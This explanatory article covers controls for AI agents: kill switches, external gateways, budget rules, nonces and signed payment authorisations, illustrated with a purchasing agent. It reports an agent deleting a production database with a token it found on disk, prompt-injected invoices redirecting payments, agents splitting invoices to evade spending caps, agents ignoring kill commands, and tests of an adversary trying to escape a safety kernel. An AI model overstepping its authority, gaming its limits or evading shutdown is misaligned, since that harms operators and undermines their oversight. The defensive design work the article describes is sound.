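# Kill switches and cryptographic checks for AI agents that exceed their limits

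## What it means to stop an agent and to check its decisions

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task by choosing and calling tools, often without a person approving each step. The tools may read a mailbox, edit files, query a database or send money. An agent works through real accounts with real credentials, so its mistakes can do more than misinform a reader, as a chatbot's would. It can pay the wrong company or delete the wrong records. Operators can limit this risk by checking each action before it runs, and cryptography can supply evidence that somebody authorised the action or that it satisfies a written rule. They can also install a kill switch, a mechanism operated by a person or an automatic rule that halts the agent or removes what it needs to act.

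Both controls need an operational boundary, meaning the set of actions, resources, amounts and times within which the operator intends the agent to act. For example, a company's purchasing agent might read invoices and pay suppliers on an approved list, with limits of $5,000 per payment and two payments a minute. A payment of $6,000, a payment to a company not on the list, or a third payment within the same minute would cross the boundary.

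### From a proposal to an action

The US standards agency NIST, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. The distinction between model and software matters because "the model never runs anything on its own," according to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models. The model emits a structured request, which other code carries out.

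In one turn of the purchasing agent's loop, the application sends the model the task, the text of an invoice and a description of each available tool, including a payment tool with fields for recipient and amount. The model replies with the payment tool's name and two arguments, a paper supplier and $4,800. The application extracts the arguments, calls the bank, and puts the bank's response into the next message to the model. The loop repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle as planning, acting and reflecting. It grades systems on a five-level scale of autonomy, from a single fixed response to continuous planning and learning, and rates the security risk higher at each level because behaviour becomes harder to predict and audit.

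When the model has generated a request for the $4,800 payment, no money has moved. The request is a short piece of data in the application's memory, and ordinary code can read it, compare it with a rule and discard it. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), who present the agent authorisation system *AGENTCAP*, argue that conventional security has always separated proposing an action from authorising it, and that agents tend to merge the two by running whatever the model selects with credentials that stay valid for the whole session. *AGENTCAP* therefore treats every tool call that a model generates as an untrusted request.

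A gateway sits outside the agent, receives each proposed action, and allows or refuses it. *Causality Laundering* (2026) proposes a gateway in which several layers of policy (the written rules) evaluate each tool call. If every layer passes the call, the gateway forwards it to the tool and later returns the result to the agent. If any layer refuses, the gateway blocks the call and the agent receives an error message. The gateway logs its decision either way.

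The operator cannot check every tool call before it runs. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and those operations have usually finished before the operator's application receives the reply. Anthropic would have to do the checking for these tools.

Approvals can also change between the time an agent proposes an action and the time the action is executed. For example, a manager might approve a payment and then withdraw the approval while the agent is still working through other steps. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) argues that the check should therefore happen at the moment the effect becomes durable, using the approvals in force at that moment. In tests on LangChain, a common framework for building agents, a check placed there refused 28 writes, across 23 runs, that the framework's normal path carried out without authority.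 The model had no turn between the change of authority and the execution, so a more careful model could not have caught the problem.

### Four ways past the boundary

The simplest way for an agent to exceed its limits is by mistake. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that supplies software to car rental firms, along with its volume-level backups. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* relays the founder's account that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of a system kept for testing, and did the damage with one command. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, explained that the agent had found a long-lived access token on disk and used it to call an older deletion endpoint. That endpoint deleted data immediately, although Railway's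 dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion. Railway recovered the data and has since put the same 48-hour delay on every deletion. Because the token was genuine, a check for valid credentials alone let the command through.

NIST defines agent hijacking as a form of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts malicious instructions into data that an agent may take in, causing it to act harmfully. For example, an invoice could include a line saying that the supplier's bank details have changed and that the purchasing agent should pay a new account. Perplexity's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a reply to NIST's call, links this weakness to the long-standing confusion of code with data that underlies buffer overflows and code injection. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, with no firm boundary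 between them. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao work through a similar payment case. Their system refuses a recipient supported only by untrusted content but still allows payments that the user requested.

An attacker with stolen credentials may not need the model at all. Between 8 and 18 August 2025, a group used access tokens stolen from Drift to take data from customers of Salesforce, which hosts companies' sales records. CyberScoop described Drift as a third-party AI chat agent and reported Google's count of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. In Google's own account, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) eventually advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to the Drift platform as potentially compromised. Switching off the chat agent would not have stopped attackers who already had its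 tokens.

The last way is for the agent to pursue a goal that the operator did not intend. NIST lists this separately from attacks, since a model that nobody has compromised may still engage in specification gaming (satisfying the letter of an instruction while defeating its purpose) or otherwise pursue misaligned objectives. For example, the company might tell its purchasing agent to clear overdue invoices as fast as possible, including one for $9,000. The agent could split that invoice into two payments of $4,500. Each payment is under the $5,000 ceiling, the supplier is on the list, and two payments within a minute are allowed. But the company probably set the ceiling so that a person would look at large purchases.

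A gateway can refuse an out-of-bounds payment whatever caused it. But whoever has to stop the agent and repair the damage needs to know the cause, because replacing stolen credentials won't stop an agent that splits invoices.

### Kill switches, from machinery to software

Dictionary.com dates the first record of *kill switch* to the decade before 1960 and defines it as a button, switch or other mechanism for shutting a machine down immediately. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, groups the AI version with the emergency shutdown systems of refineries and chemical plants. It uses the term for anything that could rapidly interrupt an AI system's operation or restrict the activities that feed an ongoing incident. This can range from cutting power to one chip to cutting power to a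 data centre, and the broader the act, the more it disrupts things that had no part in the incident.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops on machines, requires that a single human action trigger the stop and that the stop override all other functions in every operating mode. The stop must hold until somebody resets it by hand, and the reset must not itself restart the machine. The design must let a person press the button without having to weigh the consequences first. The standard also forbids using the emergency stop as a substitute for guards and other safeguards.

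Much of this applies to agents. The rule about restarting is easy to break in software, because many hosting systems automatically relaunch a program that has died. An operator who kills the purchasing agent's process on such a system may find it paying invoices again within seconds. The rule about not weighing consequences is harder to apply, because an agent may be halfway through a series of linked changes, and stopping there can leave the records inconsistent. For the equivalent problem in machinery, ISO requires the designer to choose a way of stopping that creates no additional hazards, which may include a predetermined shutdown sequence. Designers of agents also need to make this choice before an emergency.

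"Stopping" an agent can mean pausing, revoking, isolating or terminating, and TechTarget, a trade publication, describes versions of all four. Pausing suspends a session or a queue of transactions so that the operator can resume it later. A paused purchasing agent keeps its place in the pile of invoices, but it also keeps its credentials, so a thief with a copy of them can still use them. Revoking withdraws a credential or permission before it expires. The agent keeps running and can still propose payments, but the bank rejects them. Isolating cuts the agent's connections to networks, tools and other systems. Investigators can then examine it in its current state, although its credentials still work for anyone who uses them from elsewhere. Terminating ends the running process but does not by itself disable the credentials, so TechTarget's "hard stop" also revokes access and keys. None of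 the four recalls a payment that the bank has already made.

TechTarget also says that the switch must sit outside the model's reasoning loop. An agent might ignore a kill command, or injected text might cause it to, and either possibility is reason enough to put the switch where the agent's output cannot reach it. The article goes further and predicts that an agent able to ignore the command will ignore it, but it offers no evidence for this, and the design rule does not depend on it.

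### Hashes, signatures, nonces and expiry

A gateway that receives a request to pay $4,800 must determine where the request came from and whether anyone altered it on the way. It does this mainly with four mechanisms.

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, while changing $4,800 to $4,900 gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash. Comparing hashes can therefore show that data was altered, but not who wrote it, because anyone can compute a hash of any input.

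A digital signature uses a private key, which the signer holds, and a matching public key, which the signer publishes. Software combines the private key with the message, normally using a hash, to make a value that anyone with the public key can check. If the check succeeds, that key signed exactly this message. The checker does not have to contact the signer, which is one reason Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao sign their permissions with a standard scheme called Ed25519. The signature identifies only the key, so someone who steals the finance manager's key can produce signatures that pass every test.

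A valid signature also stays valid when somebody copies the message. An attacker who captures one signed order for $4,800 and submits it ten times could draw $48,000. A nonce, which is a value used only once, prevents this. The signer includes it in the message, and the gateway refuses any message whose nonce it has already received. An expiry time limits how long a message remains usable. In an example banking policy from Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. Expiry also reduces the number of nonces the gateway must store, since it can delete each one once its message has expired.

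Cryptography can support several separate claims about a payment, including who authorized it and whether it complies with policy. A digital signature can show that the finance manager's key signed the order. A certificate of validity is a short cryptographic proof, attached to an action, that the action satisfies a stated formal policy, for example that the amount is at most $5,000 and the recipient is on the list. Either claim can hold without the other, since a manager can sign an order for $7,000 that the policy forbids, and a payment can satisfy every rule although nobody approved it. *Beyond OAuth* (2026), a design for limiting an agent's permissions to a single task, checks the two separately. Its software drops any call whose signature is missing or invalid, then compares the remaining calls with the rules for the task.

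The third claim is that nobody has changed the record of a decision or action since the gateway signed it. The signed record, called a receipt, lets an outsider check this later, but it does not prove that the record was true when the gateway wrote it.

All three claims can be true of a foolish payment. Suppose the purchasing agent orders $4,800 of paper that the company does not need, from a listed supplier, with the manager's signature and a valid receipt. The cryptographic checks do not test whether the company needs the paper. *Agenra* (2026) uses a proof assistant to prove properties of its checking code, but it also states that its monitor confirms only that an approval exists and uses it up, not that the reviewer judged correctly. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao likewise concede that their system cannot make up for a policy that permits too much or trusts the wrong source.

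### Refusing an action and ending the ability to act

Chemical plants have long used both controls side by side. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, distinguishes interlocks from trips. An interlock prevents an operator or a control system from taking an action that might start a hazard, and it resets itself once the dangerous command has gone, so work can continue. A trip brings the plant to a safe state when it passes a set point, and it should not reset itself without good reason. A gateway resembles an interlock, an automatic kill switch resembles a trip, and a kill switch operated by a person resembles ISO's emergency stop.

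The purchasing agent needs both a kill switch and checks on its decisions. A gateway that enforces only the limits on supplier, amount and rate would approve two $5,000 payments a minute, or $600,000 an hour. If the agent has begun paying for goods that nobody ordered, the company has to take away its ability to pay. But a kill switch is too slow to prevent a single irreversible act. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which leaves a person hardly any time to notice, let alone decide, so only a refusal before execution would have helped.

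The kill switch and the gateway that checks decisions should be separate components, even though a gateway that refuses everything is already a kind of kill switch. HSE's guidance asks for protective systems to be sufficiently independent of the control system and of one another, and the same reason applies here. If an agent finds a route around the gateway, as the coding agent did when it used Railway's older endpoint, a stop that works only through the gateway won't stop it either. After the gateway refuses a $6,000 payment, the purchasing agent can still propose another, but revoking its credential at the bank ends its power to pay by any route.

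## Setting the limits and placing the check outside the agent

A gateway cannot enforce an instruction such as "spend sensibly". It needs rules that ordinary code can evaluate before an action runs, using the request itself and records that the agent cannot alter. For the purchasing agent, the company could write five:

| Limit | Rule | What the gateway needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Read invoices, look up orders, pay | The name of the requested tool |
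| Destinations | Only bank accounts on the supplier list | The account number and the current list |
| Amount | At most $5,000 per payment | The amount in the request |
| Rate | At most two payments a minute | The times of recent payments |
| Cumulative budget | At most $20,000 in any 24 hours | The total of payments made or pending |

The gateway can apply the first three rules using only the request and a stored list. The other two depend on what the agent has already done, so the gateway has to keep a history. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) calls the first kind of policy stateless and the second stateful.

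The destination rule should refer to account numbers, because a hijacked agent could put a listed supplier's name next to an attacker's account. The tool rule should list the tools the agent may use and refuse all others. In *Announcing Agent Control*, Sheth describes an agent at an unnamed Fortune 500 company that deleted a production table. Its developers had written a check that searched the agent's output for the text of the deletion command, but the agent reached the database through a different tool. Sheth co-founded Galileo, which built the product he is announcing, so the story is partly a sales pitch, but the mistake is easy to make.

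Companies usually end up with more than one policy and must decide how to combine them. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, runs eight checks in a fixed order, including ones for the amount, the destination, first payments and cumulative limits. It approves a payment if any one of the agent's policies permits it. An old emergency policy with a $50,000 ceiling would therefore make the $5,000 ceiling meaningless, which is why *AESP* requires a person to authorise any change that broadens an agent's permissions. *Trident* (2026) instead requires a tool call to pass all three of its policies: a root policy, a ceiling for the task and a narrower task policy. A language model proposes the last two. A call that fails the root policy is refused outright, while one that fails only at the task level goes to the user for review. If the task is to buy paper, for example, a payment to a listed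 furniture supplier would go to the user. Requiring a call to pass every policy seems the safer default, since a forgotten policy can then only restrict the agent further.

But adding rules also adds false denials, in which the gateway refuses an action it should have allowed. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) considers policies that each give an action a probability of violation, πⱼ, and combines these probabilities as 1 − ∏(1 − πⱼ). If ten policies each give a harmless payment a 5% chance of violation, the combined score is 40%, which could block a payment that none of the ten would have blocked alone.

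Sending doubtful cases to a person only works if there are few of them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among AI security priorities. (One of its authors co-founded a company that develops agent oversight tools.) The paper warns that people who must authorise a stream of actions they did not initiate will tire and start approving everything. The purchasing company should therefore set its ceiling high enough that routine invoices pass without review.

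### Twenty payments of $4,900

Suppose the company had written only the first four rules. The agent pays twenty invoices of $4,900 each to listed suppliers, at two a minute. Every payment is under the $5,000 limit, and after ten minutes the agent has moved $98,000 without a refusal. A more accurate check on each payment wouldn't help, because all twenty approvals were correct under those rules.

The cumulative budget fixes this. Let S be the total of payments made or pending in the past 24 hours, a the proposed amount and B the budget. The gateway allows the payment only if S + a ≤ B. With B at $20,000, four payments bring S to $19,600. The fifth would bring it to $24,500, so the gateway refuses it. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) includes a test in which an agent had instructions to bring its total transfers towards 600, splitting them if necessary, against a daily limit of 500.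 After a first transfer of 350, the verifier refused a second of 300.

The table limits spending over "any 24 hours" because an agent whose budget reset at midnight could spend $19,600 just before and another $19,600 just after. Peng and Wu's system also takes the time from the component that keeps the spending records and ignores any clock the caller supplies.

The company must also decide whose spending to add up. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compositional Policy Violations* that aliases and multiple accounts prevent a monitor from assembling the right total, even if its records are complete. If each copy of the purchasing agent has its own $20,000 budget, five copies can spend $100,000. The safest total to cap is the one the company cares about, which here is the money leaving its bank account.

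Budgets for an agent's own running costs are harder to enforce than limits on the purchasing agent's payments, because each payment request includes its amount, while the exact cost of a model call is unknown until the model has finished answering. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed incidents of agents overrunning such budgets, from public reports about 21 frameworks. Because Khan searched specifically for overruns, the collection shows that they recur but not how common they are. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) proposes several caps, the strictest of which limit a session to 20,000 tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) and ten tool calls. Its separate cap on cost blocks further calls only after one has exceeded the cap. Khan instead reserves an estimated cost before each call and refuses the call if the estimate exceeds the remaining budget. This kept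 spending under the cap in his tests, but the default estimate reserved four to six times the real cost.

### Keeping the running total correct

The rule S + a ≤ B can still fail if the gateway handles two requests at once. Suppose two copies of the purchasing agent share the $20,000 budget and have spent $15,000 of it. Each proposes a $4,900 payment. The gateway checks both against the same $15,000, finds that either would bring the total to $19,900, and allows both, so the company spends $24,800. Peng and Wu call this stale authorisation, meaning that the system acts on a permission after the facts that justified it have changed.

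Peng and Wu measured the effect by attempting 256 transfers from a shared budget that could cover only 50. When the policy engine received the running total as an ordinary input, about 80 transfers went through. Every method that tied the check to the spending let through exactly 50. Khan found the same race condition in agents that divide a budget among helper agents. A careless implementation overspent in all 30 runs, while a properly locked counter never did.

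The simplest remedy is a lock, which lets only one request at a time go through the check and the payment. But if that request is waiting for a manager's approval, every request behind it waits too. A reservation avoids this delay. The gateway sets aside $4,900 when it accepts the request, counts the money as spent when the payment goes through, and returns it to the budget if the payment is cancelled. In Peng and Wu's test, 16 unrelated transfers went ahead while one waited for approval, and a competing claim on the reserved money was refused immediately.

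In a larger benchmark, Peng and Wu ran 256 scripted purchasing workflows, with no language model involved, through their own system and two existing products. One was Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which has a built-in guard for each agent's daily cost that worked in every run. But the toolkit checked team budgets and stock before the purchases took effect, and on average 12.6 of the 71.6 purchases it completed relied on stale authorisation. Peng and Wu's system completed an average of 70.6 purchases, all valid.

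These results come from a setting where the policy records and the spending are in one database. The purchasing agent's bank is outside any such database, and for that case Peng and Wu only sketch a solution. The gateway reserves the money, sends the order with an identifier that prevents the bank from paying twice, and settles the reservation once the outcome is clear. If the bank's reply never arrives, the gateway should keep the money reserved until someone finds out what happened.

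### Rules about a whole sequence

To catch an agent that splits a $9,000 invoice in two, the company needs a rule that adds up the payments on each invoice and requires a person's approval once the total passes $5,000. A $20,000 daily budget would not catch the split. Adding up payments by supplier would also catch an agent that labels the halves as separate invoices, but it would stop some legitimate pairs of orders.

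Kurady and colleagues call this general failure a compositional policy violation, in which every step passes its own check but the sequence breaks the policy that governs the whole. Budget overruns are one of their four types. Another occurs when the gateway checks an amount too early. If the purchasing agent gets a $4,800 order approved and a later step adds $600 for freight, the company pays $5,400 even though the check was correct when it ran. As with a withdrawn approval, the fix is to check again at the moment of payment.

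Their other two types are harder to repair because the information changes on the way. In one example, an insurer requires a senior underwriter to look at any application with three or more material exceptions, and an application arrives with four. One component corrects an address, another removes a duplicate claim, and a third judges a discrepancy to be immaterial. Each acts within its remit, but the component that decides whether to escalate now counts only one exception. In the second example, each summary of a file leaves out a little more, until the human reviewer approves an application she would have referred if she had read the original documents. For both types, Kurady and colleagues propose keeping the original evidence and recalculating from it before committing. They illustrate their design with invented cases and don't measure how well it works. They also acknowledge that recomputing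 a judgement such as "immaterial" with a similar language model may repeat the error.

In *Securing Agentic AI*, Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues (2026) give examples from outside finance. An agent that allocates capacity on a 5G network might gradually move it away from the emergency services until the network misses a required recovery time, even though each change passes its local check. Lotfi and colleagues say that no deployed mechanism connects the actions that tools make available with the sequences that governing standards permit. This claim is too strong if it includes budgets, because the products Peng and Wu tested ship with cumulative cost limits. It is more plausible for standards written in prose, where somebody must first work out which sequences the text forbids. Part of the difficulty, according to *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), is that widely used policy engines such as Open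 Policy Agent evaluate each request separately, so they cannot enforce limits on history, frequency or order unless the operator supplies that information from elsewhere.

Researchers have built several monitors that keep a history. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys systems that search graphs of an agent's interactions for forbidden patterns, or check the order of events and the movement of values between calls. All of them work only if the monitor observes the relevant calls. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* notes that if an agent writes a script and runs it as one step, the policy check can't detect violations inside the script unless the environment breaks the script into smaller steps.

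### What 35 developers were using

For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams who had all worked on reducing the risks of agents. Fourteen described validating the agent's actions or results, often with a second model as the judge. Nine restricted which data or tools the agent could use. Seven had a person confirm or revise the agent's actions, and only three described stopping an agent that ran past its expected time or budget. One developer's agent could never use a confidential sales database together with Google Search, a simple rule about a combination of steps.

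The counts are not adoption rates, because each developer analysed the controls for one risk of their choice, and a developer who did not mention access control may well have had it. The sample also comes from one company and leans towards people who already think about risk.

Even so, many of these developers had little confidence in their controls. Thirteen said that mature controls did not yet exist, and 17 worried that their existing controls behaved inconsistently, often because the controls themselves ran on language models. The developers typically wrote their agents' limits into the prompt, and one remarked that such constraints "are not really constraints". The model may ignore the purchasing agent's $5,000 ceiling if it exists only in the prompt, and a ceiling set in code holds only if the agent cannot get around that code.

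### Four properties of an external check

In *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) argue that anything that influences an agent can also reach a check running inside the agent's own process. Code in that process could replace the check, skip it, or act through a route that never calls it. They set out four properties a check needs to prevent this.

The check needs four properties. First, it must run as a separate process. The agent may send it requests but cannot write to its code, configuration or stored data. Second, it must sit on the only path to the action, so the agent cannot pay without passing it. Third, it must fail closed, meaning that the action is refused if the check is missing, broken or unreachable. Dobrin and Chmiel apply this to whole systems as well as single requests, so an agent that cannot reach its check at start-up does not start. Fourth, signed evidence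 must be kept outside the agent, in a log that third parties can verify and that depends on a key the checking process does not hold.

None of these ideas is new in security. The only-path requirement is probably the hardest to meet. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes an operating system for agents, first reported that the system checked all 123 paths from the agent to the system. A later count found 59 paths, 43 of them checked, and the paper withdrew the earlier claim. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) forces an agent's network traffic through a gate, but this does not cover an agent that writes to a shared file that another program then acts on.

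Keeping the credentials outside the agent reduces the problem. Zhou and Zhang describe systems in which an intermediary holds the service credentials and carries out approved operations itself. If only the intermediary can log in to the bank, a purchasing agent that finds another network route to the bank still cannot pay. The operator must also make sure that the agent cannot find spare credentials, since the PocketOS agent got past its intended limits with a token it found on disk.

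### One payment through the gates

Dobrin and Chmiel's kernel is a gateway written in the programming language Rust, with four gates in front of it, any of which can refuse a request. The gates would handle the purchasing agent's $4,800 payment in the following sequence.

1. The web server in front of the payment service asks whether the request has authorisation before passing it on. This gate catches requests that would otherwise bypass the application, for example through a port that somebody left open.
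2. The application's own checking layer, the main enforcement point, examines the request before it reaches any protected code.
3. A third gate sits at the exact place where the program calls the payment tool, in case somebody has misconfigured the layer above.
4. The client software that contacts the kernel contains a circuit breaker. After repeated errors or timeouts the breaker "opens" and refuses requests at once. When a waiting period has passed, it lets one trial request through to find out whether the kernel has recovered.

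The kernel then compares the payment with the policy and returns a signed decision with an expiry time and a nonce. If the reply is unreadable or its signature is wrong, the client treats it as a refusal. The payment goes ahead only if all four gates and the kernel allow it.

The company fixes the kernel's list of functions at compile time, so an agent cannot register a new one while the kernel is running. Rules that have to change during use sit in a separate helper process that accepts changes only from certain roles. In that helper, an empty set of patterns for a path means "allow everything." The kernel treats setting an empty set as a privileged operation, but this is still an odd default for a system designed to fail closed. An operator who clears a list by mistake would allow everything on that path, when they probably expect the opposite.

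### What the proofs cover

Dobrin and Chmiel used two automatic tools to prove that the system fails closed. One of them, Z3, checks logical formulas. They applied it to a simplified model of the gate and showed that in every state where the gate is set to fail closed and passes a request, the kernel answered "allow" and no communication error occurred. They also confirmed that the gate in the model can be set to fail open, so the theorem is not true merely because nothing could go wrong. The guarantee therefore holds only if the operator sets the gate to fail closed.

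A proof about a model can miss a mistake in the real program, so the authors used a second tool, Kani, to check the Rust code that runs in production. They checked the function that decides whether the circuit breaker permits a call. Its three inputs are the breaker's state (closed, open or half-open), whether the waiting period is over, and whether a trial request is already under way, which gives 12 combinations. Kani confirmed that the function permits a call only when the breaker is closed, half-open with no trial under way, or open with the waiting period over.

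This guarantee is real but much narrower than a proof that the kernel is safe, because it covers only what happens when the kernel is slow, broken or unreachable. The code that evaluates policies, checks signatures and maintains the log has been tested but not proved correct. Both proofs would also still hold if the company entered a limit of $50,000 when it meant $5,000. The circuit breaker runs on the client's side, so if the client shares a process with the agent, the agent might tamper with the breaker. The company would then be relying on the gates further out.

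The project's history shows why tests alone can mislead. The kernel was first written in Python, and that version and the later one gave identical results on 1,000 requests. After deployment, the first daily comparison of the running system against its full set of test cases found nine differences that the earlier sampled checks had missed.

### The tests on a self-modifying system

The kernel's main test used a replica of a research system that proposes and applies changes to its own components, which is nothing like a purchasing agent. The system comes from the authors' own company, ARYA Labs, and the kernel governs it in production. The authors tested an exact replica of that deployment because they thought it unwise to expose confidential data to an adversary. A purpose-built program then tried to escape by rewriting the protected core, which included the policy, the kernel and the gate.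 It mixed these attempts with harmless changes to other components.

Of 1,000 proposed changes, 704 targeted the core, and the kernel refused all of them. It allowed the other 296, which were harmless. Allowing these matters as much as refusing the rest, since a gateway that refused everything would also have stopped all 704. Setting the system's permitted autonomy to zero turns on the kill switch. With it on, the program proposed 300 more changes, and the kernel refused them all, including 91 harmless ones, as a kill switch should. In a separate campaign of 6,240 authorisation requests, many with forged or reused permissions, none got past the check.

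The people who built the kernel also built the adversary and chose the kinds of attack, and no outside team has yet attacked a live deployment. Many of the 704 attempts were probably similar, so the lack of failures is little evidence that the kernel would withstand other kinds of attack. Outsiders can rerun the proofs and the smaller robustness tests from the public code, but the results on the self-modifying system come from the company's own records. The evaluation also covered only the kernel's decisions, not whether the changes it allowed took lasting effect.

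The most important assumption is that the adversary could not read the operator's signing key or alter the helper process's environment. The paper states this assumption but does not test it. An agent that obtained the key could sign its own permission. The results are good evidence that the kernel refuses unauthorised changes when its keys are safe, but not evidence of how well a typical company protects its keys.

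The published latency figures are hard to combine into a single estimate. With 20 simultaneous requests, 99% of the Rust version's replies arrived within 496.9 milliseconds, against 920 for the Python version. On the production host, the kernel met a requirement that 99% of replies arrive within 10 milliseconds. Its performance worsened at 100 simultaneous requests and has not yet been measured under sustained load. A half-second delay is negligible for an agent that pays invoices, but it could matter to one that makes thousands of small file operations. Because the system fails closed, an outage of the kernel also stops the agent, so an attacker could block the company's payments by flooding the kernel with requests.

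### The case for checks inside the agent

Dobrin and Chmiel contrast their kernel with products that run inside the agent's process, including Galileo's Agent Control and the Microsoft toolkit that Peng and Wu tested. Microsoft (2026) says the toolkit's policy engine intercepts every action before it runs. Dobrin and Chmiel reply that the engine can check an action only if the agent's software calls it, so a code path without a hook goes unchecked. As vendors, they have an interest in rating their own system as the only one with all four properties, but that interest doesn't affect the point about hooks.

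Sheth argues for hooks because gateways miss what happens between an agent's input and its output, including which tool it chose and with what arguments. That is true of a gateway that only filters the text going in and out, but the purchasing company's gateway receives every tool call, including the arguments. Sheth is right, however, about steps that never leave the agent. Suppose the agent summarises an invoice and leaves out the note "duplicate, already paid". The gateway then receives an ordinary request to pay $4,800 to a listed supplier. A hook on the summarising step could compare the summary with the invoice and catch the omission.

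Observing more steps also helps with rules about sequences. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) argues for evaluating every step, even when nothing needs blocking, because each step adds to the history used in later decisions. In introducing its Agent Control Specification, Microsoft says that general policy engines have no model of an agent's loop. They need instructions on when to run a check and what information to collect, which software inside the agent is well placed to provide.

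Most of these authors recommend checks both inside and outside the agent's process. *aiAuthZ* (2026) presents an external gateway and describes in-process defences as complementary to it, even though an attacker can influence the environment they run in. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, offers in-process steering and suggests policy on the tool gateway as the "hard guardrail" for when steering is not enough. Dobrin and Chmiel propose running Galileo's policies at their kernel's gate.

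If the purchasing company combines hooks with the gateway, the hooks should only be able to make the gateway stricter. A hook's report comes from the agent's own process, so a hijacked agent could forge it. The gateway can safely hold a payment for human review when a hook reports a possible duplicate invoice, but it should refuse a $6,000 payment that exceeds the limit even if a hook reports that the payment is fine.

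## Signing the authority for each action

The gateway can check that a $4,800 payment is within the purchasing agent's limits, but this check does not show that anyone with authority asked for the payment. Any program that can reach the gateway could send the same request. The company can close this gap by requiring a signed authorisation with every payment.

### An authorisation for one payment

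Suppose the agent has read an invoice for $4,800 from a listed paper supplier. It sends the details to an authorisation service, a separate program whose private signing key the agent cannot read. The service confirms that the finance manager has allowed the agent to make this kind of payment, fills in six fields and signs them together.

| Field | Value for this payment | Attack it stops |
|---|---|---|
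| Agent | The purchasing agent's public key | Another program copies the authorisation and uses it |
| Operation | Pay | Someone presents permission to read an invoice as permission to pay it |
| Payee | The supplier's account number | Someone redirects the money to another account |
| Amount | 480,000 US cents | Someone raises the sum |
| Expiry | 30 seconds after signing | Someone finds an old, unused authorisation in a log and submits it |
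| Nonce | A random number | Someone submits the same authorisation twice |

The agent attaches the authorisation to its payment request and signs the request with its own private key. The gateway then runs five checks and refuses the payment if any fails.

1. It verifies the service's signature, which fails if anyone has changed any field.
2. It compares the expiry time with its own clock.
3. It verifies the agent's signature on the request, using the public key in the authorisation. A thief who copied the authorisation but not the agent's private key fails here.
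4. It compares the operation, payee and amount with the payment it is about to send to the bank.
5. It looks up the nonce and, if the nonce is new, records it as used.

The fifth check has to look up and record the nonce in a single step, or the gateway could treat the nonce as unused for two copies of an authorisation that arrive together. This check should also come last. If the gateway recorded the nonce before the other checks, an attacker who had seen the real nonce could put it in a forged authorisation, and the gateway would then refuse the genuine payment.

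The signer and the gateway also have to write the fields in exactly the same form. If the software joined the fields without separators, account 12 with amount 3480 would produce the same text as account 123 with amount 480, and one signature would cover both. They must agree on units too. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 to let shopping agents pay with signed messages called mandates. AP2's *Payment Mandate* specification defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but its example gives a maximum of 100.50. One verifier might read that as $100.50 and another as about a dollar.

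The fields of an AP2 mandate are otherwise close to those in the table. They include the payee, the amount and the payment card or account, and the published examples add a nonce and the name of the intended verifier. The expiry time is optional. A mandate also contains a hash of the merchant's signed checkout, which ties the payment to one basket of goods. The purchasing company could use a hash of the invoice in the same way. AP2's *Glossary* calls the general idea dynamic linking, a payment security requirement that ties the payer's authentication to a specific amount and payee.

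### What fails without the nonce or the payee

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, compared four versions of a payment verifier in a simulation at eBay. A version that checked only the signature and the expiry time stopped none of the attacks. Adding a nonce stopped attackers who resubmitted a payment in its original setting, but not those who redirected it to another merchant or task. Adding a hash of the task, agent, merchant and permitted scope instead stopped the redirected payments but not the resubmitted ones. Only the version with both the nonce and the hash stopped all the attacks.

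These results follow from the logic of the checks, so they show which fields a verifier needs but not how often anyone attempts such attacks. They also concern AP2's first version. The second, released in April 2026, added defences against replay, according to *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026).

Two incidents show what the other fields are for. The token used to delete PocketOS's database was long-lived and permitted deletion, so a short expiry or a narrow operation field could have prevented the damage. The thieves who stole Drift's tokens could use them from their own machines. If the tokens had also required proof that the sender held a private key, the thieves would have had to steal the key too.

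### Signing before the invoice arrives

The finance manager cannot sign every routine payment, and she may be asleep when an invoice arrives. AP2 handles this with two signatures. The user first signs an "open" mandate, which sets limits and specifies the agent's public key. When the agent finds something to buy, it uses its own key to sign a "closed" mandate for that exact purchase. The verifier receives both mandates. In the published example, the user allows up to $200 at one merchant for one hour, and 13 seconds later the agent signs a payment of $199.

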